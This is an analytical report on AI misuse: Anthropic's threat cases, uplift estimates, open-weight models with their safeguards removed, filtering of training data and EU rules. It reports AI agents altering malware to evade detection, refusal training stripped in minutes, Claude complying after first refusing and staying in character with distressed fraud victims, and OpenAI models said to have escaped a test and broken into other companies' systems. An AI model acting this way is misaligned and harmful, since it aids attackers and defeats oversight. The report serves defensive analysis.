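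Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share that scored medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The score adds ratings for the user's threat profile, Claude's contribution and the actual or possible impact, whereas traditional risk formulas multiply such ratings. Suppose each rating runs from 0 to 1 and counts for a third of the total. A user with clear criminal intent (0.8) who obtains working malware (0.7) but has no known victim (0) would score 50 by addition and 0 by multiplication. Adding the ratings makes sense for deciding whom to investigate first, but it means that scores can rise even when harm does not.

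Better detection could also explain the increase, as the researchers acknowledge. The higher-risk share would have risen by the same amount if the mix of attackers had stayed the same but investigators had become about 2.5 times as likely to catch and document a higher-risk account relative to a low-risk one. That would be a big change in one year, but it is plausible because Anthropic started building new detectors for this kind of attacker after two prominent cases in 2025. Guru and colleagues conclude that the number of attackers is growing too, but a rising share within a selected sample can't show that.

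### From one extortionist to many groups

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes the earlier of those two cases. A criminal used Claude in a campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish stolen data and usually demanded between $75,000 and $500,000. Claude helped with the break-ins and analysed victims' finances to work out how much to demand.

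Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a campaign by a group that the company attributes to the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person worked for two to ten minutes. But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

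The third report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic found that this way of working had spread to criminals, political activists and other governments. The cases, which Anthropic describes as its "most notable and novel" rather than typical, are good evidence of what attackers can now do with a model, but not of how many are doing it.

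It is tempting to trace a trend through the number of victims in the three reports, but the numbers measure different things:

| Case | Number of organisations | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | At least 17 | Organisations possibly affected in one month |
| Chinese-linked espionage, 2025 | About 30 | Targets, with "a handful" of confirmed intrusions |
| Russian-linked espionage, 2026 | More than 20 | Targets, including some in planning or reconnaissance |
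| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | About 200 | Customers of one breached software supplier |
| Activist against European parties, 2026 | 42 | Targets, at least 14 of them breached |

Press accounts have confused targets with victims. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* says Anthropic claimed that the Chinese group breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of breaches.

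### Espionage against Ukraine and its suppliers

Anthropic connects the Russia-linked campaign to Midnight Blizzard. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) says Western intelligence agencies attribute that group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Most of the targets were government, military and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, along with companies that make military drones. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, which is again a stronger claim than Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts organisations that were targeted.

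Anthropic confirmed that the group had stolen email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. The group exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and copied all the development software for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies from a government authority in North Africa.

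AI probably helped most with speed. When security products began to detect the group's malware, AI agents altered it until the products no longer detected it. Detecting malware normally gains defenders some time, because the attacker has to replace it. Anthropic thinks attackers can now, "at least in theory", make replacements faster than defenders can detect them, but it gives no measured times for either side.

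Russian intelligence was breaking into foreign governments long before language models existed, and it could have assigned more programmers to this campaign. Claude may therefore have saved the group work without adding much to what it stole. The group's list of targets is also consistent with real uplift, in which the group used the time it saved to attack organisations it would otherwise have left alone.

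### The ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic banned several groups of accounts that it suspects belonged to affiliates of the collective. The account holders took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment-card records and hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

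Anthropic distinguishes these findings from the attackers' own claims, such as the affiliates' claim that they could control the car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

In one attack, an affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, an affiliate collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A small criminal group is less able than an intelligence service to hire people to do such work, so the uplift was plausibly larger than in the Russian case. But ShinyHunters already had a record of large thefts, and Anthropic doesn't compare the speed of these attacks with that of the group's earlier ones.

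### Stolen keys

Two of the affiliates' successes are relevant to how dependence affects misuse. One was stealing API keys, the secret codes that let a company's software send requests to a model at the company's expense. The affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The activist in the table used stolen keys throughout a month-long campaign.

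A stolen key saves the attacker money, can be resold, and makes the attacker's requests look like the victim's, but it doesn't make the model more capable. Since the affiliates had their own Claude accounts, the key may have added little to what they could do. Passing as the victim probably mattered more. If a company normally sends 50,000 requests a day and an attacker adds 500, traffic rises by 1%, which is easily lost in normal daily variation. The same 500 requests would be much more conspicuous on a new account. Identity checks don't help either, because the key's owner has already passed them.

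Canceling the key to stop the attacker can also hurt the victim, because every program that relies on the key stops working until the company installs a new one. For one of the insurance offices in the earlier example, the disruption might last ten minutes or several days, depending on how many programs used the key and whether anyone remembered which ones. Anthropic describes no such disruption, but the possibility gives a provider a reason to hesitate before cutting off an account that a hospital may be using.

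This kind of misuse exists only because companies use language models, and as more companies use them, there are more keys to steal. It is the clearest support so far for the hypothesis that attackers have more to exploit when institutions use models. The stolen keys' contribution to total harm is unknown, since the attackers might have done much the same damage with accounts they paid for.

Criminals have begun to attack AI suppliers directly. A Russian-speaking criminal stole keys from one supplier and then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. According to Anthropic, every attempt to reach the model failed, and none of the key thefts involved a breach of its own systems.

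### Breached suppliers

In their other relevant success, the affiliates broke into a company that provides software over the internet and from there took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A breach of another supplier exposed thousands of customers.

These customers depended on shared software, not on a language model, and the breaches would have exposed them even if neither they nor their suppliers had ever used AI. Claude helped the attackers find and copy the data, but so many organisations lost data at once because they kept it with the same supplier. Mexico's tax database similarly held a whole country's records in one place.

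Anthropic says the affiliates took victims' keys from the companies that supplied the victims' business software. A firm can therefore lose its key without anyone breaking into its own network, and an attacker can then use that key against others. A company that wants to protect its access to a model also has to find out which suppliers hold its keys.

### Dependence that the user can't see

Some people depend on Claude without knowing it. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Moonshot of secretly passing customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as its own model Kimi's. It says Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and used some of the exchanges to train its own models. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but it could see the requests arrive.

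If Moonshot did pass some Kimi requests to Claude, a customer who kept Kimi as a backup for Claude may have had less protection than it seemed. During a Claude outage, those requests would have failed too, unless Moonshot switched them back to Kimi. A list of providers and their data centres wouldn't have revealed the connection.

People who misuse language models can also become dependent on them. The August 2025 report describes North Koreans who had fraudulently obtained remote jobs at technology companies to earn money for their government. They appeared unable to do basic technical work or write professional messages without AI. If so, they couldn't have kept the jobs without a model, but they didn't necessarily need Claude, since they could have moved to another provider after a ban.

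### Fraud, influence and surveillance

The main fraud case in the September 2026 report involved a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio used Claude to write messages from more than 4,700 invented people, and users had to pay to keep talking after using up a quota. In two weeks of April 2026, at least 25,000 people exchanged messages with these characters, though not all of them necessarily lost money.

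Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, or roughly 94 for each person. Someone typing one message a minute for eight hours a day would send 6,720 in two weeks, so the studio would have needed about 350 people working every day to match Claude's output. Few frauds could afford that many workers, at least where wages are high. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so a filter would have had little to detect in the text. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and Claude stayed in character even though it had noted the harm in its reasoning.

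Influence operations produced large volumes of text but usually reached few people. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic identified got little response. Anthropic rated eight of its nine influence cases on a six-level scale of reach. One was at the lowest level, three were at the second, three were at the third and one was at the fourth. The fourth-level case was a pro-Russian operation in the Central African Republic whose material a local radio station broadcast every day. Anthropic may see some operations before they have had time to find an audience, which would lower these ratings. Still, the pattern suggests that a model makes propaganda easier to write but does not ensure that it finds an audience.

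Surveillance may be the most harmful of the three. A consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a system designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. Nobody has counted the people harmed. In Iran, an organisation that Anthropic links to the security services claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year. It also used Claude to analyse more than 155,000 social media posts and single out 39 opposition accounts.

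The effect of a ban depends on whether the user needs the model to build something or to run it. The same distinction explained why blockchain traders kept trading during outages. The dating apps needed Claude for every reply, so banning the studio's accounts would have stopped the characters from replying until the studio found another model. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from using Claude to develop the Malian system further, but it did not affect the finished system, which runs on locally installed models.

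### Estimating uplift from an incident

Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. But it sees only what the attacker did with AI, so it has to estimate what the attacker would have done without AI.

One method is to estimate how much labour the model replaced. If a model does a share *a* of the work, each operation takes only 1 − *a* as much human effort as before, and the same people can carry out

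1 / (1 − *a*)

times as many operations. For the Chinese espionage campaign, where *a* was between 80% and 90%, that is five to ten times. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people, which matches the upper end if one person did the remaining work.

Both estimates leave out some human work. People built the software that directed Claude, which Klein said was the hardest part, and they also had to check Claude's findings, some of which were false. If checking took another 10% of the original effort, the gain at *a* = 90% would fall from ten times to five.

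The share of work a model does in an operation does not determine how much harm it adds. Suppose the model does 90% of the work in two operations. If an intelligence service would otherwise have assigned ten people to the job, the model saves it nine salaries, but the victims lose exactly what they would have lost anyway, so the uplift is zero. If the operation is run by a lone criminal who could never have recruited nine accomplices, the model might account for nearly all the damage.

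Outside experts raised a related objection in 2025. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the methods in Anthropic's account were already available off the shelf. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, wrote that it was still unclear "which tasks were truly accelerated by AI" and which could have been done with ordinary tools. The September 2026 report gives more detail about the attacks but doesn't settle the question. Anthropic acknowledges that the methods are familiar but argues that the costs have changed.

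Outages could provide a partial control group. Wu compared traders' activity during outages with their activity at other times, and security companies could do the same for attackers. If a group's attacks slowed sharply whenever Claude was down, the group probably depended on Claude. If the attacks continued at the same pace, the group either had a substitute or had used Claude mainly for preparation. Because outages are short, security companies would need many attacks to study and would need to know when each one took place to within a few hours.

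### Checking a company's account of itself

Anthropic has mixed motives for publishing these reports, because an account of stopping a dangerous attack suggests both that its model is powerful and that its safeguards work. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulators would eliminate open-source models, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. LeCun wasn't neutral either, since Meta had released open-weight models of its own.

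A more specific complaint about the November 2025 report was that outsiders couldn't check it. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that it lacked the technical traces that investigators normally publish so that others can look for the same attack. Klein said that Anthropic had shared these privately. The September 2026 report includes them for many of its cases, and Martin writes that security experts have largely applauded it. Such traces help confirm that an attack took place and who was behind it, but only Anthropic's own records would show how much of the work Claude did.

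Outside sources support some of Anthropic's account. Microsoft had already described the Russian-linked group's attacks on hotel Wi-Fi in July 2026. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an influence operation in Kenya, and outside investigators alerted it to the one in the Central African Republic. Anthropic also admits failures that it would probably have left out of pure advertising. In one of the Chinese surveillance cases, Claude refused to help, then complied when the user asked again. In another, it complied over many sessions.

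None of this shows how much misuse there is. Martin notes that the September report gives no overall figures for the misuse Anthropic detects, though it analyses individual campaigns in more depth than OpenAI's comparable reporting. Adding up different companies' cases wouldn't give a total, because the same people often use several models. The dating studio, for example, used at least three, from more than one provider.

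However, that overlap could help estimate how many cases the companies miss. Suppose Anthropic detects 40 of the criminal groups that use both Claude and ChatGPT, OpenAI detects 30, and 6 groups are on both lists. OpenAI has found 6 of Anthropic's 40, or 15%. If it finds the same share of all such groups, there are about 200 in total (30 divided by 0.15). The two companies have found 64 of them between them, so about 136 remain undetected. The method assumes that each company finds groups independently. Tips like the one about Kenya put more groups on both lists and make the estimated total too low, so the companies would have to exclude detections that came from tips.

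Official crime statistics are also of limited help. They start from what victims report, and someone who believed a dating profile belonged to a real person can't tell the police that a language model wrote the messages. A company that has lost its customer data may never learn what the thief used. Police can record more such cases if they seize the offender's devices, but mostly ones they have already solved.

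### Why the strongest models are missing

Except for one case of distillation (training a model on another model's answers), none of the misuse in the September 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. One explanation is that their safeguards worked, and two cases directly support this.

The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities. When Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, it switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's best model. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff chose these models because they considered them less well protected. In the other case, a researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu could get help only from two of Anthropic's weakest models, because filters blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical.

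But attackers had little opportunity to misuse the strongest models. Anthropic has never released Mythos to the general public. Withholding it is a safeguard, but doesn't show how well Mythos would resist a determined user. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and then from 1 July, or about 65 of the 274 days from December to August. The accounts that Guru and colleagues studied all date from before Fable 5's release.

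A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The September report describes 37 cases other than distillation. If Fable was available for 24% of the period, and attackers would have chosen it a share *q* of the time when it was, then

chance of no Fable cases = (1 − 0.24 × *q*)³⁷

even if its safeguards did nothing at all. If attackers had chosen it one time in ten, the chance would be about 41%. A higher figure for *q* might be 27%, the share of proposed code changes that named Fable among programmers who had used it before and had it back. The chance would then be about 9%. The calculation treats the cases as short and evenly spread over the period, when some lasted for months and others ended before June. Still, the absence of Fable cases is fairly weak evidence for its safeguards without the two cases that support them directly.

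The September 2026 report might also have missed misuse of Fable in August that investigators were still working on, because it appeared only about ten days after the period it covers. Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its account two months later.

Safeguards probably explain part of the pattern, and limited availability explains much of the rest. In the two cases where safeguards clearly blocked someone, the users continued with other models. The bird flu researcher got much weaker help as a result, while Zhipu moved to another leading model and may have lost little. The protection from one model's safeguards therefore depends on how capable the best less-protected alternative is. Some alternatives run on private computers, where no provider can observe them.

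## Open-weight models with safeguards removed

Anthropic could ban the studio behind the dating apps because its requests went to Anthropic's machines. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, or weights, and cannot cut off anyone who has downloaded them. This makes misuse harder to stop, but it also protects a hospital or a small firm from a provider that raises its prices or shuts down.

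### Why these safeguards differ in kind

To bypass a hosted model's safeguards, a user has to get the unaltered model to answer while the provider may be watching. Someone who has the weights can remove the model's refusal training, which is often easy, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The developer can't recall the altered copy, and people can keep using the old version even if the developer publishes a safer one.

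Safeguards stop almost no attempts on an altered copy of a model, so the harm depends on how many people try and how much the model helps them. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 attempts got past a model's safeguards and led to 5 harmful outcomes, or 1 in 20. If all 10,000 attempts are made on an altered model that is only a tenth as helpful, its help is decisive in 1 in 200, which leads to 50 harmful outcomes.

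Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. When the safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), the model refused no tasks on offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

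### Ten minutes and 13 million downloads

In May 2026 the Financial Times (FT) and the AI safety group Alice tested altered versions of models from Meta and Google. The FT reported, in an article republished by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, that it had removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes with publicly available software and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 gave help with a chemical attack and card theft, and wrote stories about child sexual abuse.

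The tests show that refusal training on these models barely slows down someone who wants to remove it. They provide much less evidence about uplift. One question was about the lethal dose of a poison, which toxicology references also give, and the article doesn't report whether the answers were correct. The abuse stories are different because the text itself is harmful, even if the user does nothing further with it.

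The developer of the removal software told the FT that, by his own figures, people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had 13 million downloads in total. That is an average of about 3,700 per model, though a few popular models probably account for most of the downloads.

The 13 million downloads show that altered models are easy to find and that many people probably want them, but they don't show how many people use the models or how many misuse them. A company whose test system downloads a model 40 times a day would add 14,600 downloads in a year, while someone who downloads a model once and puts it on a website could serve thousands of people. Some people want an altered model for violent fiction, for security work or because the original refuses harmless questions, and others never run the copy they download. Counting crimes committed with these models would require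 evidence from the crimes themselves.

Google told the FT that safeguard removal is a known problem for all open models and that it tests its own before release. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said Meta doesn't publish models it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it can reduce the risk sufficiently. Developers should concentrate on testing before release, since they have little influence afterwards.

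### What an internet scan can see

The security company SentinelOne and Censys, which maps internet-connected devices, scanned for 293 days for publicly reachable copies of Ollama, a program people use to run language models on their own machines. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 separate installations in 130 countries. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so the owners of these installations had opened them to the internet, perhaps by mistake.

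The researchers could read the system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave, in roughly a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5% of these prompts could enable harmful activity, or about 1.9% of all the models observed, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. The rate may be similar among the other models, but this is unconfirmed. The share across all the models could be anywhere from about 1.9%, if none of the unreadable prompts were harmful, to about 77%, if all of them were.

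The 7.5% is a judgement about what the instructions could enable. SentinelOne also applied a stricter test and found 201 installations whose standard instructions explicitly switched off safeguards, a count it calls a lower bound. A model retrained to stop refusing needs no such instruction, so it could look ordinary in the scan.

The scan also missed every model on a computer that couldn't be reached from the internet, where a careful criminal would keep one. It could detect which models were installed and whether they could operate other software, and about 48% of the installations could. It didn't record what users asked or what they did with the answers. Even an installation with harmless instructions may be useful to criminals, because a stranger can send it requests at the owner's expense.

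The total depends heavily on how installations are counted. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, a separate count, found about 10,600. SentinelOne scanned repeatedly over 293 days, so its total includes machines that were online only briefly, and 36% of the installations it found appeared just once. Some may be the same home computer counted again under a new internet address. About 23,000 installations produced most of the observations, so that figure is a better estimate of how many were available to strangers for long periods.

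Confirmed attacks are more direct evidence that criminals use these models. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes a campaign in October 2026 that ran mainly on DeepSeek's model and targeted more than 200 organisations, with confirmed intrusions at nine. The article doesn't establish whether the attackers altered the model or ran it themselves, so they may have used DeepSeek's hosted service.

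### How long a closed model's safeguards can delay misuse

A criminal can replace a well-protected closed model with an open-weight one only if the open-weight model is capable enough. AISI tested the hacking abilities of several models and found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag behind closed models at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index in October.

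| Measured by | Abilities | Gap between open-weight and closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |

AISI's figures suggest that the gap in hacking narrowed. Epoch AI's October figure doesn't show that it widened again, because the two organisations use different tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public tests understate the general gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from companies that host open-weight models badly, which would lower the models' scores.

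An open-weight model only a few months behind the leading closed models can still be much less capable. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot released its weights. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 software flaws, while the leading closed models, tested with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, compared with 28.5 for the best closed models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this result shows a danger mainly to small, poorly protected organisations.

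The safeguards on a closed model delay a criminal until somebody bypasses them or an equally capable model becomes available without them. If open-weight models are six and a half months behind closed ones and a bypass takes 12 hours, the delay is 12 hours. Even safeguards that hold for two years delay someone who is willing to use an open-weight model by only about six and a half months. Once that model is available, the safeguards may still stop people who don't know about it, and they keep customers' accounts from being used for crime.

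Cost is unlikely to add much to the delay. One of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Running a large model privately takes expensive hardware, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less earlier.

Restricting Anthropic's Mythos can still be worthwhile if defenders use the months before open-weight models catch up, although Uren (2026) concludes that progress in those models makes the debate over restriction "moot". AISI regards the gap as time to prepare, and a hospital that replaces an outdated system before an open-weight model can attack it benefits permanently. But preparation may be slow. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes had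 reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. Bengio and colleagues also found little evidence on the practical effectiveness of measures meant to make society more resilient to AI.

The gap between open-weight and closed models may change. Closed models made an unusually large advance in hacking in April 2026, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match it. Chinese developers may also match it without releasing the weights, since they have become more cautious about doing so.

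### The case for open weights

A firm with its own copy of a model can keep using it when the original provider has an outage, changes the model, goes bankrupt or has to cut off its customers. AISI lists this stability as a benefit of open weights. It also lists privacy, because the firm's data can stay on its own machines.

Most firms will rent computers to run a large model, and those computers can fail too. But several hosting companies can offer the same weights, so a customer can change hosts and keep the same model, and its prompts and workflows should behave much as before. The Pentagon did not have this option when it removed Claude. For a firm worried about losing its supplier, two hosts of one open-weight model may be a more practical backup than two closed models, although a second host does not protect against the model's own mistakes.

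Competition between hosts also keeps prices down. The bank Revolut says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. This is one company's account, and it doesn't mention whether code quality changed. Even so, being able to switch gives a customer some protection against price rises from its current provider.

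Outsiders can also study a model whose weights they hold. AISI's researchers need access to weights for some safety work, and much of the evidence on how to protect open-weight models comes from people who tried to break them. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that a wide choice of models makes it harder for a government to interfere with access to information.

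An open-weight model helped defenders in July 2026, when Hugging Face, which hosts a large public collection of models and datasets, investigated a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. Its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they first tried leading hosted models, but safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This also kept the records, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company.

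OpenAI soon announced that two of its own models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from a test and carried out the intrusion, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Closed weights had not stopped these models from reaching other companies' computers, while safeguards, either other providers' or OpenAI's own, had hindered the victim.

Hugging Face has an interest in open weights, but its conclusion is modest. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines and says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could also approve trusted security teams in advance, which would have prevented the refusals without releasing any weights. Advance approval would not have kept the attack records private, however, and a small organisation might not get it in time.

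### Independence against control

GLM-5.2 didn't refuse to work with attack code, which made it useful to Hugging Face but worried SaferAI. When the model runs on a private machine, no provider can check whether the user is a defender or an attacker.

Other open-weight models create the same conflict. A provider can't reach the copies that hospitals and criminals run themselves, so both are protected from its decisions. If the developer built in a way to disable copies remotely, it could stop some misuse, but hospitals would again depend on the developer. Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, argues that defences built with open models can stop millions of attacks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can.

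Institutions could get private copies of a closed model under contract, as the Pentagon did with Claude. This middle option between a public release and a fully hosted service would protect them against outages and sudden cut-offs without giving the weights to everyone. But they would still need the provider for new versions, every extra copy would add to the risk of theft, and a small clinic has little chance of negotiating such a deal.

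A developer that is unsure whether to publish a model's weights has reason to wait, because it can still publish them later but can't take them back once they are out. Waiting has a drawback for users, who stay dependent on hosted models in the meantime.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training makes a model refuse to provide dangerous information without erasing it, so undoing the training makes the information available again. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the model's original training text. Someone who wants the missing ability then has to find the material and train the model on it.

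*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models whose training data had been filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of training meant to restore that knowledge, and were the most resistant in all but one comparison. Ordinary further training didn't restore the knowledge either, though it has weakened some other safeguards.

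In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by actively suppressing medical knowledge while training on filtered text. In a model with a billion parameters, restoring that knowledge took an attacker over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. Leading models are hundreds of times larger, so the result may not carry over to them.

The extra cost also has to deter the most determined attacker. If restoring an ability cost $500 after filtering and $10,000 after suppression, most hobbyists would give up, but a single person who paid could publish the restored model for everyone else to use for free.

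Filtering probably works best for specialised facts the model can do without, such as details of a pathogen. Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary programming. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that information with both good and bad uses is difficult to filter, but still considers filtering safer than relying on safeguards added later. An agent with web access may also look up some of what its training left out. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the FT that a filtered model might be too "naive" to notice malicious use.

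Filtering can also take useful knowledge away from defenders. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a technique that may limit this loss. Developers confine the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model during training, then remove that part from the public version. Trusted users could receive the complete model. This would help recognised laboratories, but somebody would still have to decide whom to trust.

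### Releasing weights in stages

Developers can also decide separately for each model whether to publish its weights. Before releasing its gpt-oss weights in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. That version still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3, according to *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. This is a better test than counting refusals, because it measures how dangerous an attacker could make the model after release. It doesn't cover better training methods that attackers may discover later.

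DeepSeek adopted a formal policy on 3 December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) says the company will assess hosted use and downloadable weights separately, and test the weights without the filters that protect its own service. It will rate each model in four areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the conditions:

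| Model's ability in an area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the best open-weight model | Standard procedure |
| At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Risk analysis, measures to reduce risk, tests without filters and approval by an ethics committee |
| At least equal to leading closed models | Evidence of a safety margin below critical limits, and committee approval |

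Comparing a model with what people can already download makes sense because another copy of an existing ability adds little uplift, but the baseline rises whenever someone publishes a more capable model. If a rival does so, DeepSeek can use its standard procedure to release a model that would have needed special approval the day before. Several companies following the same rule could each make small, defensible releases that together greatly increase the capability available to download. Preventing this would then depend on the limits on dangerous abilities, and DeepSeek sets its safety margins by expert judgement, without fixed numbers.

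Other Chinese developers have also limited what they release, after their government proposed export controls on offensive AI. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship model private, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' hacking abilities. Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. Staging a release this way gives defenders time to make repairs without permanently withholding the model from users.

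If these policies last, the gap between closed and downloadable models could widen, and safeguards on closed models would delay misuse for longer. But customers would lose some of their independence. ChinaTechNews points out that users outside China might get DeepSeek's best models only as a hosted service, and have to run older or less capable ones on their own machines.

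## How European law treats dependence and misuse

DeepSeek wrote its own conditions for releasing weights and can drop them at any time. The European Union has binding rules on misuse and dependence, in separate laws. The AI Act mainly addresses the harm a model could do. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to prepare for the failure of a technology supplier. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines, and its strictest rules will soon apply to ChatGPT.

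### When a model counts as a systemic risk

The AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". General-purpose models, which include all the leading language models, can do many kinds of task. Hacker and colleagues set out the three parts of the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

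Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act also uses computing power as a stand-in. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

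Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold. Training a model with half as many parameters on the same text would take 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, even if ten times as many people used the smaller model.

The Commission can still designate the smaller model. *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant part of the Act, lists criteria for designation that include the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. These criteria are the closest the Act comes to measuring dependence. The Commission must also update the threshold when technical progress makes it outdated.

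### Duties and dates

Providers of these models have to notify the European Commission, test the models (including with simulated attacks), and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* summarizes these duties. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds detail and names four risks that providers should always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

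Hacker and colleagues write that companies that follow the code are presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, states that the code gives no such presumption. Providers may still rely on the code to demonstrate compliance if the authorities have found it adequate.

The duties take effect in stages:

| Date | What starts to apply |
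|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties by the Commission |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models already on sale before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

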